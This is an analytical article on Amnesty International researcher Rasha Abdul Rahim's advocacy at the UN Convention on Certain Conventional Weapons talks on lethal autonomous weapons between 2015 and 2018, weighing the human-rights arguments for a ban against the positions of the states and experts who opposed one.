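# Rasha Abdul Rahim and the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, 2017 to 2019

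## The UN forum and Abdul Rahim's work before the expert talks began

Rasha Abdul Rahim, a specialist in arms control and human rights, worked for Amnesty International and spoke publicly on its behalf while governments discussed lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva. Once activated, these weapons select targets and apply force to them without further human action. Amnesty wanted states to ban them by treaty before any army or police force acquired them. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose member states adopt a decision only if none of them objects. A few governments could therefore block a ban that nearly all the others supported, which is why Abdul Rahim's statements paid so much attention to the governments that opposed one.

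### From arms control to Amnesty Tech

Abdul Rahim studied modern and medieval languages at Cambridge and joined Amnesty while taking a master's degree in international relations. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Rasha Abdul Rahim*, the campaigner recalls working in many teams at Amnesty before settling in the arms control team. The work there covered armed drones, the conventional arms trade and the campaign for the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty. Abdul Rahim was "centrally involved" in that campaign, according to the Forum on the Arms Trade's biography, *Rasha Abdul Rahim*.

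In the same year Amnesty joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (now Stop Killer Robots), a new coalition of non-governmental organisations that sought a treaty on autonomous weapons. Amnesty International's *Towards a ban on killer robots* (2021) describes the organisation as a founding member. Abdul Rahim traces a closer interest in autonomous weapons to that time.

Abdul Rahim's job titles at Amnesty shifted from arms control to artificial intelligence. In April 2015 the title was Campaigner on Arms Control, Security Trade and Human Rights. By August 2018 it was Researcher/Advisor on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, according to Amnesty International's *UN* (2018), a press statement. The Forum on the Arms Trade biography, which is no older than November 2019, lists Abdul Rahim as Deputy Director of Amnesty Tech, leading its work on artificial intelligence and big data and still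 responsible for autonomous weapons. GISWatch's *Rasha Abdul-Rahim*, another biography, also lists a seat on the campaign's Steering Board. Abdul Rahim therefore helped run the coalition as well as speaking for one of its members, though the two bodies issued separate statements.

### A framework treaty and its protocols

The CCW, adopted in 1980 and in force since 1983, aims to ban or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes a two-layer structure. The main treaty contains general provisions, such as how to join, and separate protocols contain the rules on particular weapons. The five protocols cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Membership varies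 by protocol. In July 2023 the CCW had 126 states parties and the laser protocol had 109. Any party may propose a further protocol at any time. A ban on autonomous weapons would have been the sixth, and campaigners already spoke of "Protocol VI".

They cited the laser protocol most often as a precedent. In 1995 CCW states prohibited the use and transfer of laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, and UNODA gives this as an example of a ban that came before anyone had used the weapon. In the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), states welcomed the continued absence of any confirmed use. The campaign saw the protocol as an answer to the objection that nobody can regulate a weapon that does not yet exist. Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the campaign, told delegates in 2015 that military lawyers had also called the laser ban and the later bans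 on landmines and cluster munitions unnecessary and unwise.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to definition. For lasers, states only had to define one kind of device, designed to blind, whereas many weapons may have some degree of autonomy. India asked at the same 2015 meeting when an existing system, improved bit by bit, becomes a new weapon. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom the chair had invited to speak, called the task of defining autonomy "straight-forward".

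CCW states must adopt a negotiating mandate, a formal decision to begin drafting, before they can write a treaty or protocol. Under a discussion mandate, delegates hear experts, exchange views and report back. States decide whether to begin negotiations at their annual meeting or at the Review Conference, a larger gathering held about every five years. Discussion mandates on autonomous weapons lasted one year in this period, so states also had to agree each year to continue the talks.

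### The consensus rule

The consensus rule rests largely on habit. The decision-making article in the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) does not use the word "consensus"; it only refers the conference to Article 8 of the treaty. Prizeman (2026), writing for the UN's disarmament office, observes that UN disarmament negotiations have traditionally sought consensus whatever the formal rules of the body. States later made this explicit for the expert group on autonomous weapons, whose 2018 mandate required it to work and adopt its report by consensus. Wareham (2017), the campaign's coordinator, reproduces the mandate in *Report on Activities*.

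Suppose 89 states attend a Review Conference and one proposes a mandate to negotiate a ban on autonomous weapons.

1. The sponsor circulates a draft decision, and delegations discuss it and suggest changes.
2. The president consults the doubters and revises the wording.
3. In the final plenary the president asks whether any state party objects.
4. Eighty-eight favour the draft and one objects. The president cannot declare it adopted.

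The forum does not take votes, so the 88 cannot outvote an objector. They can give up, move the project to another forum, or soften the draft until the objector stops blocking it, most obviously by replacing "negotiate" with "discuss". If the countries cannot agree even on that, and the old mandate has expired, the talks stop. The objector needs no allies or counter-proposal. Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) treats a single country's power to block a proposal as the central danger of the forum.

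Consensus requires only that no government objects, so a government may dislike a decision and stay silent. The rule also has an advantage for anyone who wants a treaty to bind the strongest armies. China, India, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all belong to the CCW, so a text adopted by consensus is one that none of them was willing to block.

### What campaigners could do in Geneva

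Non-governmental organisations take part in CCW meetings as observers. Under the draft rules of 2006, they could attend public meetings, receive the documents and supply written contributions at their own cost. They could also speak in plenary if the presiding officer invited them and the meeting approved. Working groups normally met in private.

Much of the useful work took place outside the sessions. According to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2015), the campaign brought 50 campaigners from a dozen member organisations to the April 2015 experts' meeting, held three side events, and met separately with delegations from most of the participating countries. Seven member organisations, including Amnesty, addressed the meeting.

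Observer organisations had no part in decisions and could not join or block a consensus. According to Wareham's later report, only states may submit working papers, the official documents in which a delegation sets out a position or proposes wording. An organisation with a draft treaty therefore had to find a government willing to table it. Observers' access to meetings also depended on the states. In November 2024, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted observers, so the annual meeting went ahead informally, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia's objections to civil society* (2024) recounts.

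### The demands of April 2015

The CCW took up autonomous weapons on 15 November 2013, when its annual meeting accepted a French proposal for four days of informal talks in May 2014. The mandate was "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area, and the chair was to report under his own responsibility, so the report would not commit any government. Two weeks after the talks, Amnesty International (2014) supported a prohibition that would apply in and out of armed conflict, in a written statement to the UN Human Rights Council. States agreed to meet again, and delegates from 90 countries met in Geneva from 13 to 17 April 2015.

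Amnesty published a briefing and a press statement that week, *Ban killer robots before their use in policing puts lives at risk*. The statement quotes Abdul Rahim, whom it describes as "at the CCW talks in Geneva". During the session on international law, Amnesty asked states to consider human rights law and policing, but Wareham's record does not name the speaker.

Abdul Rahim said it was time for states to "ban killer robots both on the battlefield and in policing". Amnesty International called for a pre-emptive ban on the development, transfer, deployment and use of autonomous weapons, for armed conflict or law enforcement. In its 2015 briefing, *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Amnesty said the ban should include "less-lethal" systems, such as robots that fire electric-shock darts or tear gas.

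Until such a ban existed, Amnesty asked states for a moratorium. Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, had proposed one in 2013, to last until states agreed on an international framework. Amnesty wanted governments to support the call publicly and to carry it out, with less-lethal weapons included. The briefing added some smaller requests:

- Each government should write a national policy on autonomous weapons that takes account of its human-rights obligations.
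- States should send human-rights experts to the CCW meetings.
- They should consider an informal working group on human rights within the CCW.
- The Human Rights Council should keep the subject on its agenda.

A state that still wished to develop an autonomous weapon should first have to show that each specific use would be lawful.

Half of this fell outside the scope of the CCW, the forum where Amnesty raised it. The convention applies to armed conflict, including civil wars since a 2001 amendment, but its first article excludes riots and other internal disturbances. Even a perfect Protocol VI would not have covered police robots. Amnesty acknowledged this in the briefing, which is why it also appealed to the Human Rights Council. It therefore needed two sets of institutions to act, while the diplomatic effort was going into one.

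### Meaningful human control

In April 2015, most delegations were not ready to talk about a ban, but many were ready to talk about meaningful human control, a phrase that Amnesty's briefing credits to Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation in the campaign. (The organisation is named after the provision of the Geneva Conventions' first Additional Protocol that obliges states to review new weapons for legality. Delegates constantly cited that provision, so the records can be confusing.) Article 36's *Key issues for debate on autonomous weapons systems* starts from existing practice, in which people expect humans to control when, where and how weapons are used, as well as their effects. Increasing autonomy might erode that expectation.

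The word "meaningful" excludes control that is only a formality, such as when a machine selects a target and a person merely presses a button to attack it. Meaningful control requires a person to do more than approve the machine's choice. How much more was unsettled, and Amnesty acknowledged that the term had no agreed or legal definition.

That openness helped the phrase spread. Of the 32 countries that spoke in the opening debate, 18 expressed interest in it, though this did not amount to support for a treaty. The campaign saw a requirement of meaningful human control as another form of the ban it wanted, since it would tell states what they must keep rather than what they must not build, and "the result is the same". Several governments did not see it that way. France found the notion "too vague", India said its doubts had deepened since the previous year, and Pakistan, which supported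 a ban, said it was "equally confused". The United States preferred to speak of human judgment, exercised at every stage from development to use. On that reading, a commander's decision to launch the weapon might be enough, and the dispute over a ban would continue as a dispute over the definition.

### The decision of December 2016

The campaign wanted states to set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) at the annual meeting in November 2015, and then to adopt a negotiating mandate at the Review Conference at the end of 2016. A GGE is the CCW's usual working body, open to all interested states, and earlier ones had led to new protocols. At least a dozen states backed the idea in April 2015. The United Kingdom supported only another informal meeting, India was cautious, and Russia did not commit itself.

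States held a third informal meeting in April 2016 instead. The meeting recommended a GGE by consensus, as EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, noted in a statement supporting the plan. The Review Conference still had to approve the recommendation, and it was uncertain whether Russia would agree. Russia had said that formal discussions would be premature. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Wareham travelled to Moscow in September to argue for the group. Abramson (2017) reported in *Talks to Explore 'Killer Robots' Ban* that Russia did not block consensus, and the conference created the GGE on 16 December 2016.

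The new body was to meet for ten days in 2017, with Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India as chair, and report to that year's annual meeting. It had no mandate to negotiate. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed the decision in *Formal talks should lead to killer robots ban* (2016) but called the allotted time "the bare minimum". The conference's official list of participants includes eleven of the coalition's member organisations but not Amnesty, which did put out a media statement.

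The number of states calling for a ban rose from nine to 19 during 2016, but the CCW had 123 parties, so even a majority vote would not have produced a ban. The consensus rule therefore does not fully explain the missing mandate, though it did mean that formal discussions could not begin without Russia's consent. The group's first meeting was then delayed until November 2017 because several states, above all Brazil, had not paid their dues.

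## The human-rights argument for a ban, 2015 to 2019

Abdul Rahim made the case for a ban most fully in "The weaponisation of AI", a short chapter in the 2019 volume of Global Information Society Watch, a collection of reports on technology and human rights. The chapter carries both Abdul Rahim's name and Amnesty's, and some passages repeat Amnesty's 2015 briefing almost word for word, so Abdul Rahim's own position is hard to separate from the organisation's. The briefing had concentrated on policing and left the law of war mostly to other organisations. The chapter added arguments about the law of war, biased data and the danger of an arms race.

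Abdul Rahim describes autonomy as a continuum. The proposed ban would not cover drones that a person flies by remote control. Weapons further along the continuum would have software that makes "critical determinations about life and death". The ban would begin where meaningful human control ends, but Abdul Rahim does not say exactly where that is. As a result, much of the argument applies strongly to some autonomous weapons, such as a drone that hunts people in a town, and hardly at all to others, such as a ship's gun that shoots down missiles.

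### Soldiers, machines and the law of war

International humanitarian law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants. It also forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. In the 2019 chapter, Abdul Rahim argues that autonomous weapons could not make either judgment in a crowded and changing environment. The chapter relies on Christof Heyns, who told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that such decisions take common sense, an understanding of people's intentions and sometimes compassion.

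The US government read the law differently. Its working paper for the GGE, *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), starts from the premise that these duties bind combatants, not machines. An earlier US paper, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), states that the machine need not judge whether a target is military. The commander makes the legal judgment when activating the weapon, and can confine it to a particular area. In one American example, a commander can lawfully lay anti-tank mines in a mountain pass without knowing which tank will set them off.

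This works where the commander can predict what the weapon will meet. If the weapon operates over a town for hours or days, the judgment made at launch soon goes out of date. Abdul Rahim's unqualified statement that autonomous weapons could not comply is therefore too broad for missile defence, but much more persuasive for weapons that search for people among civilians.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in a collection of papers published by UNODA (2017) that machines might eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. He reasoned that a robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when the target is uncertain. It feels no fear or anger, and it can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. It also need not share the human failing of fitting new information to existing beliefs, which Arkin thinks contributed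 to the US warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

Arkin's earlier essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, lists revenge for heavy losses among the causes of war crimes. Arkin wrote that if robots did better than soldiers, there might even be a moral duty to use them. Arkin considered a ban premature but supported the moratorium Heyns had proposed, which was also Amnesty's fallback. In 2017 Arkin still thought robots able to reason ethically in battle were probably "a decade or two away".

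The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) uses existing weapons as evidence for the claim about accuracy. US aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Accurate weapons can also carry smaller warheads. Robots that scout ahead of a patrol reduce the need for soldiers to return fire immediately, when they have little time to check for civilians.

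Many of these examples show the value of guidance or better information, not of letting a weapon choose its target. The bridge, for instance, was a target chosen by people. Some of the weapons in the paper do select what they hit, but those are aimed at objects such as incoming rockets and enemy tanks.

Abdul Rahim replies that the contrast between emotional humans and dispassionate machines is a "false dichotomy". Algorithms reflect human biases, so machines are fallible too, and emotions such as empathy can lead to mercy. This rebuts the idea that machines are free of human failings, but Arkin already expects robots to be imperfect and asks only whether they would harm fewer civilians than soldiers do. A biased machine could still meet that test. The possibility of mercy doesn't settle the matter either, unless mercy saves more people than panic and revenge kill, and Abdul Rahim offers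 no evidence about that.

Later in the chapter, Abdul Rahim gives a better answer when she proposes combining human judgment with the speed and data processing of machines. An autonomous weapon should then be compared with a well-equipped soldier, not a frightened one with poor information. Human control would preserve most of the benefits described in the American paper. Her answer is weakest when events move too fast for a person or the radio link fails, both of which Arkin gives as reasons why armies want more autonomy.

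More recent experience has not made the promise of precision more convincing. In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, written for the Review Conference of November 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross observes that the most technologically advanced wars have brought widespread devastation and no better outcomes for civilians. This observation is about whole wars, so it cannot show how those wars would have gone with other weapons.

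Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) gives more specific evidence, from software that helps armies find targets. Some of these tools locate people through mobile-phone data, which shows only roughly where a phone is and cannot show who is carrying it. A person using these tools still makes the final decision, but if an autonomous weapon used the same data, nobody would be there to catch a mistake.

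### A drone with electric-shock darts at a protest

Police use of force falls under human rights law alone, which sets stricter tests than the law of war. Armies may attack enemy combatants because they are combatants, whereas police need a reason to use force against each person. The law also allows different weapons in each setting. Amnesty International pointed out in its 2015 briefing that tear gas is illegal in war but sometimes lawful in policing. A military review of a new weapon is therefore of little use in deciding whether police may use it.

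The briefing gave examples of robotic weapons for police, all of which still needed a person to aim and fire them. One was the ShadowHawk, an American drone that could reportedly fire Taser darts. Its maker had sold the drone to police in Texas, but stated on its website that the weapons were not available to police. In the 2019 chapter, Abdul Rahim mentions the drones that Israel used in 2018 to drop tear gas on protesters in Gaza, and expects more autonomous systems to follow.

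Suppose a later drone that can choose its own targets is hovering over a march when a man runs towards the police line holding a metal pole. Neither Abdul Rahim nor Amnesty analyses this case, but the chapter's five tests for potentially lethal force can be applied to it.

| Test | Question at the march | Where a machine fails, on Abdul Rahim's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Does a law that meets international standards permit this use of force? | Abdul Rahim identifies no failure peculiar to machines. A parliament could pass such a law, but the drone would still have to meet the other tests. |
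| Necessity | Is the man attacking someone, or running away from something? | The drone would have to understand his intentions in a fast-changing crowd. |
| Last resort | Would a warning or a conversation stop him? | Persuasion and de-escalation take empathy and negotiating skill, which algorithms are unlikely to reproduce. |
| Proportionality | Is an electric shock, and the fall after it, too much for the threat he poses? | Officers must match their response to each situation. A drone armed only with darts has one response. |
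| Accountability | Who answers for it if he was harmless? | Nobody can put the drone on trial, and its makers and commanders could not have foreseen what it would do. |

Police usually class electric-shock darts as less-lethal, so officers need not be trying to save a life when they fire them. They must still try non-violent means first. Amnesty uses the word "less-lethal" because such weapons sometimes kill.

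The man's own behaviour might also change. Amnesty argued that people react differently to a robot, cannot negotiate with it, and may have no way to signal that they are giving up. Human Rights Watch adds that peaceful protesters wear masks and carry mock weapons, and that a machine might mistake a walking cane for a gun. It also describes a researcher's test of a model that an autonomous weapon could use. The model would have used force against a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair because it predicted that wheelchairs would move forwards, and more data increased its confidence in the error.

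The arguments that autonomous weapons would fail the tests of necessity, last resort and proportionality are all predictions about what the weapons will be able to do. Abdul Rahim wrote that the skills needed to assess a threat "cannot be automated". That was easier to defend in 2019, before AI systems could hold a fluent conversation. A machine that tries to calm a frightened man with a pole is no longer far-fetched, though talking fluently is not the same as calming him. In 2025 Human Rights Watch was more careful, writing that it saw little prospect "at present" of a weapon that could defuse a standoff as a person can.

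The law on protests has moved closer to Abdul Rahim's position. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, said states should not develop or operate autonomous weapons unless they first establish that the weapons' use respects the right to life. In 2020 it said police must never use fully autonomous weapons capable of lethal force at an assembly. This wording might not cover a drone armed with darts, and Amnesty had asked for a ban on less-lethal systems partly to prevent such a gap.

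### Personal data and biased errors

A weapon that picks out particular people needs data about people, and Abdul Rahim's chapter objects to such weapons on two grounds. Developers would have to collect personal data in bulk to train the targeting software, which could lead to mass surveillance. The data would also contain historical biases that the software would reproduce and amplify. Neither objection applies much to weapons that recognise only tanks or rockets.

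The chapter's example of bias is a test of Rekognition, Amazon's facial-recognition tool, by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Snow (2018) reported the result for the ACLU in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*. The ACLU compared photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and the software wrongly matched 28 members to people who had been arrested. Eleven of the 28, or 39 per cent, were people of colour, who made up about 20 per cent of Congress. By those figures, the software falsely matched roughly one in ten members of colour and one in 25 of the others.

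Amazon objected that the ACLU had used Rekognition's default threshold, which accepts matches with a confidence score of at least 80 per cent. The company called this the wrong setting for public safety and recommended 99 per cent, in a reply excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018). Amazon also reran the test on a larger set of photographs and found no misidentifications, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). The ACLU answered that in 2017 Amazon and an Oregon sheriff's office had published instructions for searching arrest photographs with the threshold set at 85 per cent.

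Amazon's reply weakens the test as evidence that such errors are unavoidable. A higher threshold reduces false matches, though the software also misses more true ones. The ACLU's answer shows that police might not use the higher threshold, even when the vendor helps write the instructions. In ordinary policing, an officer can at least compare the two photographs before acting. An autonomous weapon would act without that check, which is why the example matters to Abdul Rahim's case.

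Human Rights Watch reports similar disparities in other software. Three commercial programs that guessed gender from photographs had error rates of at most 0.8 per cent for light-skinned men. For darker-skinned women, the rate was above 20 per cent in one program and above 34 per cent in the other two. Guessing gender is a different task from matching a face to a suspect, and these figures date from 2018, so they are weak evidence about the best systems of 2026. Developers can often reduce such gaps with more data on the people the software gets wrong. Human Rights Watch warns that collecting that data could mean more surveillance of already marginalised groups, so addressing Abdul Rahim's second objection may worsen the problem raised in the first.

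### Unpredictable weapons and an arms race

Abdul Rahim also argues that autonomous weapons would be unpredictable. Without human oversight, they are vulnerable to design faults, hacking and deception. As they grow more complex, nobody can foresee all the ways their parts will interact with each other and the outside world. Encounters between autonomous weapons would be even less predictable, and would endanger soldiers and police officers as well as civilians.

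The argument also includes predictions that the major powers would race to acquire the weapons, that the software would spread to armed groups, and that conflicts might escalate by accident because the weapons are so easy to deploy. These claims concern international security more than human rights, and only the spread of the weapons had appeared in the 2015 briefing.

The United States proposes testing as the response to unpredictability. In its 2019 paper, it accepted that a weapon that struck civilian objects at random would already be illegal, and argued that states have every incentive to build reliable systems. An arms race weakens that incentive, since a government that fears falling behind may accept a less reliable weapon. In 2015 Amnesty could still say that nobody had deployed a fully autonomous weapon. By 2026 the ICRC considered autonomous weapons "already a reality" and warned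 that AI that responds differently from one occasion to the next makes them much harder to predict.

### Who answers for an unlawful killing

States must investigate unlawful killings, punish those responsible and compensate the victims. Abdul Rahim argues that autonomous weapons would leave nobody to punish, a problem human rights lawyers call the accountability gap. A court cannot try a machine, and programmers, manufacturers, commanders and political leaders could not reasonably foresee how it would behave in every situation. Commanders could not stop it without meaningful human control. Victims and their families would therefore have no effective remedy.

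A commander is criminally responsible for a subordinate's crime if the commander knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. Human Rights Watch argues that a commander may have no warning of what an autonomous weapon will do, and that punishing a machine makes no sense. It adds that suing the manufacturer may also fail, because military contractors in the United States are generally not liable for harm that their products cause. But it accepts that courts could probably convict anyone who used such a weapon with a clear intention to kill unlawfully, so the gap in accountability concerns killings that nobody intended or foresaw.

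Supporters of the technology deny that responsibility disappears. Arkin wrote that a human must always bear it, whether a scientist, an industrialist, a policymaker, a commander or a soldier. The United States argued that existing law is sufficient and that automatic logs of a weapon's actions could make investigations easier. The GGE itself affirmed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS adopts 2018 report*.

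Abdul Rahim has identified a real problem, because saying that someone must be responsible does not show that a court could convict that person. But the chapter overstates the problem in two ways. A commander may be reckless in releasing a weapon precisely because nobody can foresee its behaviour. And victims can receive compensation without a criminal conviction, because the state also has a duty to provide it. A government could accept liability for whatever its autonomous weapons do, which would leave a gap mainly in criminal punishment.

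Amnesty's 2015 briefing cited US drone strikes in Pakistan, where human operators had direct control and the United States had still not opened the investigations that Amnesty requested. Amnesty concluded that autonomy would distance people further from killings. But the Pakistan strikes also show that human control does not produce accountability when a government refuses to investigate, and better logs would not help if the government kept them secret.

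### The objection that better machines cannot answer

The arguments about distinction, police force, bias and unpredictability depend on what machines can do, so better technology could weaken them. Changes in the law could narrow the accountability gap. The argument from dignity doesn't depend on the state of technology or the law. In the chapter, Abdul Rahim asks whether people should delegate the decision to use force to a machine at all, and argues that doing so undermines the right "not just to life, but to a life with dignity". Heyns (2017) called killing decided by a machine "death by algorithm".

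Human Rights Watch, which states the argument most clearly, objects to how the decision to kill is made, so its objection would stand even if the machine never made a mistake. It argues that a person can understand what a life is worth and must live with having taken it, while software processes the target as data. Amnesty had expressed a similar reservation in 2015, when it said that ethical questions would remain even if engineers solved every technical problem.

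The legal basis for this argument is weaker than the moral one. Abdul Rahim cites Article 10 of the treaty on civil and political rights, but that article protects the dignity of people in detention, not protesters or soldiers in battle. Human Rights Watch relies on broader sources, including the preambles of the main human rights documents and the Martens Clause, a provision in several treaties on the law of war that protects people under "the principles of humanity" where no specific rule applies. A government that opposes a ban can accept these principles but still deny that they forbid a particular weapon.

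If Arkin turned out to be right and robots killed fewer civilians, a ban for the sake of dignity would lead to some people's deaths. Abdul Rahim does not confront this choice, having assumed in the chapter that the machines would do worse. The philosopher Robert Sparrow comes closer to confronting it in *Robots and respect*. He thinks the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have admitted, but still defends the intuition that there is something wrong with such targeting.

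The dignity argument supports a ban on weapons that target people, but not on systems that only shoot down rockets. By 2026, two leading advocates of a treaty had adopted that distinction. Human Rights Watch wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that inherently lack meaningful human control, and to regulate the rest. The ICRC would prohibit those that target people and those that are unpredictable, and says it does not seek to ban all autonomous weapons. It asked CCW states to put these rules in a new protocol, which would not cover police use under the convention's present scope. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that does.

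## November 2017 to November 2018: the call for treaty negotiations

The GGE met three times between November 2017 and August 2018. It could recommend a negotiating mandate for the annual meeting to adopt. Abdul Rahim's statement came out on 27 August 2018, the first day of the third session, when states were about to decide what the group would recommend.

### November 2017: five days instead of ten

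The group lost half of its meeting time for 2017 because of the unpaid dues. The CCW's president, the British ambassador Matthew Rowland, moved the first session from April to August and then cancelled it. Brazil, which had paid nothing since 2010, settled its debt later in the year after an appeal from the campaign. It called for a ban when the group met on 13 November.

Eighty-six countries attended. Iraq and Uganda also called for a ban, which brought the number of countries supporting one to 22. Brazil told the meeting there was "enough critical mass" to start developing a legally binding instrument. Venezuela asked for new law on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 states. Two of the invited experts said inspectors could verify a ban much as they verify the ban on chemical weapons, with help from industry.

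Abdul Rahim is not on the campaign's delegation list for this session. Amnesty's delegates were Ara Marcen Naval and Patrick Wilcken, according to Wareham's report on the November meetings. At a campaign side event, Marcen Naval spoke about human rights and the likelihood that police would use autonomous weapons, so Amnesty was already making its policing argument in Geneva.

A week later, states at the annual meeting gave the group ten more days in 2018, again for discussion only. The group was to identify possible options "without prejudging policy outcomes". The campaign, which called 2017 a "lost year", had wanted at least four weeks, but few states argued for more than two, mainly because of the cost. Officials then tried to bring the next session forward to February, but went back to the April date because of problems with room availability and funding.

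### April 2018: who supported what

Abdul Rahim was in the campaign's delegation for the session of 9 to 13 April. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign Delegation* (2018), a provisional list from the week before, lists both Abdul Rahim and Wilcken for Amnesty, while Wareham's later report lists only Abdul Rahim. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) does not list Amnesty among the April speakers, so Abdul Rahim probably attended without speaking.

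Eighty-four countries took part. Austria, China, Colombia and Djibouti were new supporters of a ban, bringing the campaign's count of supporters to 26. At least 32 states wanted new international law of some kind. The campaign listed twelve states as opposed: Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Wareham also counted about two dozen states, mostly European, that saw no need for new law "at this time". The larger figure presumably includes governments that were unconvinced but had not ruled out a treaty.

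On the last day, China said it wanted to negotiate a protocol against the use of fully autonomous weapons. This looked like the campaign's biggest gain, since no other permanent member of the UN Security Council supported a ban. When the campaign asked for details, the Chinese delegation replied that it did not want to ban the weapons' development or production. Under such a protocol, China could build and store them, and other countries would have reason to do the same in case China used them. A ban on use would still have some value, since the laser protocol covers only use and transfer.

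China's definition weakened the offer further. Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen, in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, list the five features of the weapons China had in mind:

- They are lethal.
- They are fully autonomous.
- Nobody can stop an attack after activating them.
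- They cannot discriminate between the conditions of an attack.
- They can evolve.

If a weapon must have all five characteristics to fall under the ban, an off switch is enough to exempt it. A weapon that attacks regardless of conditions would already be very hard to use lawfully. The campaign still counted China among the 26 states that supported a ban, but marked it with an asterisk.

States took no formal decisions in April. In a closing statement published by Human Rights Watch (2018), the campaign asked them to commit in November to negotiations, and suggested they could finish a new protocol by the end of 2019. Political support grew over the summer. In May the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, pledged to help states work out new measures, and in July the European Parliament called for negotiations. Belgian parliamentarians urged their government, one of the twelve opponents,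 to support a prohibition.

### The statement of 27 August

Amnesty International's press release for the August session quotes four paragraphs from Abdul Rahim alongside Amnesty's institutional position. Abdul Rahim began by saying that killer robots were "no longer the stuff of science fiction", and mentioned drones with artificial intelligence and automated guns that can choose their own targets. Abdul Rahim also said that technology was moving much faster than international law. These remarks were a reply to governments that considered the subject too speculative for a treaty, though Abdul Rahim did not name a particular weapon.

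Abdul Rahim then argued that a ban could prevent an arms race between world powers, and asked the states in Geneva to "come up with an ambitious mandate". The quotation does not specify what the mandate should be for, but in its own text Amnesty called on states to support the negotiation of new law, and noted that they could agree to begin negotiations at the annual meeting in November.

Amnesty asked for legally binding standards to keep humans "at the core" of the critical functions. In the background notes, it also repeated the campaign's demand for a total ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. The campaign treated the two demands as equivalent, but they could differ in practice. A rule about human control applies most naturally when someone uses a weapon, so a state might comply with it and still build a system that could operate without a person. A total ban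 would forbid building such a system. But the wording about control was more useful that week because it was close to what some governments were prepared to propose.

The last two quotations are about policing, which Abdul Rahim said the discussion had "largely overlooked". As evidence, Abdul Rahim cited existing drones that can fire electric-shock darts, tear gas or pepper balls, and the Gaza drones that also appear in the 2019 chapter. Abdul Rahim called the Gaza drones "semi-autonomous", so they would have fallen outside a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Their use showed that security forces were willing to release tear gas from the air, but it was still a prediction that those forces would let a drone decide whom to gas.

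The forum was badly suited to this request because the CCW does not cover ordinary policing, and the group's mandate concerned *lethal* weapons, which seems to leave out tear gas and darts. Some delegations objected to the word "lethal", but they were talking about war. The chair's summary, in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), records several who thought that a focus on lethality would neglect injuries and damage to protected objects.

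Amnesty, rather than Abdul Rahim, named the governments obstructing treaty negotiations: France, Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It said all six were already known to be developing autonomous weapons systems. Amnesty also somewhat overstated the support for its position. It wrote that 26 states had called for a "total ban", but the campaign's list of 26 included China, which did not want one. It claimed that most states at the April session supported new law, but the campaign could list only 32 that had said so individually. The claim is true only if statements by blocs such as the Non-Aligned Movement count for all their members.

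Firstpost (2018), an Indian news site, took its quotation of Abdul Rahim from the written statement, so the quotation does not show that Abdul Rahim was in Geneva. Two days after the statement's release, an Amnesty representative spoke in the debate on what states should do next. Reaching Critical Will's list of speakers identifies the representative only as "Amnesty International (Ms.)", which is not enough to credit the speech to Abdul Rahim.

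### A treaty, a declaration or existing law

Surber (2018), in *Summary report on the 2nd Session of the Group of Governmental Experts*, counted more than 82 countries at the August meeting. The countries discussed the possible responses on Wednesday 29 August.

Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a negotiating mandate for a binding agreement that would keep the critical functions of lethal autonomous weapons under human control. States could have accepted the mandate before agreeing on which weapons to prohibit and which only to regulate. Human Rights Watch (2018) supported the proposal and wanted negotiations to begin in 2019. The Non-Aligned Movement had also asked for a binding instrument, with both prohibitions and regulations.

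France and Germany preferred a non-binding political declaration, which they had first proposed in 2017 together with a code of conduct. Governments would affirm that humans must keep control over the use of force and remain accountable for it, and the declaration might also cover transparency and technology reviews. The two countries argued that it would send a strong signal, record what states already agreed on and give the CCW time for deeper discussion. They thought both sides of the treaty debate could accept it.

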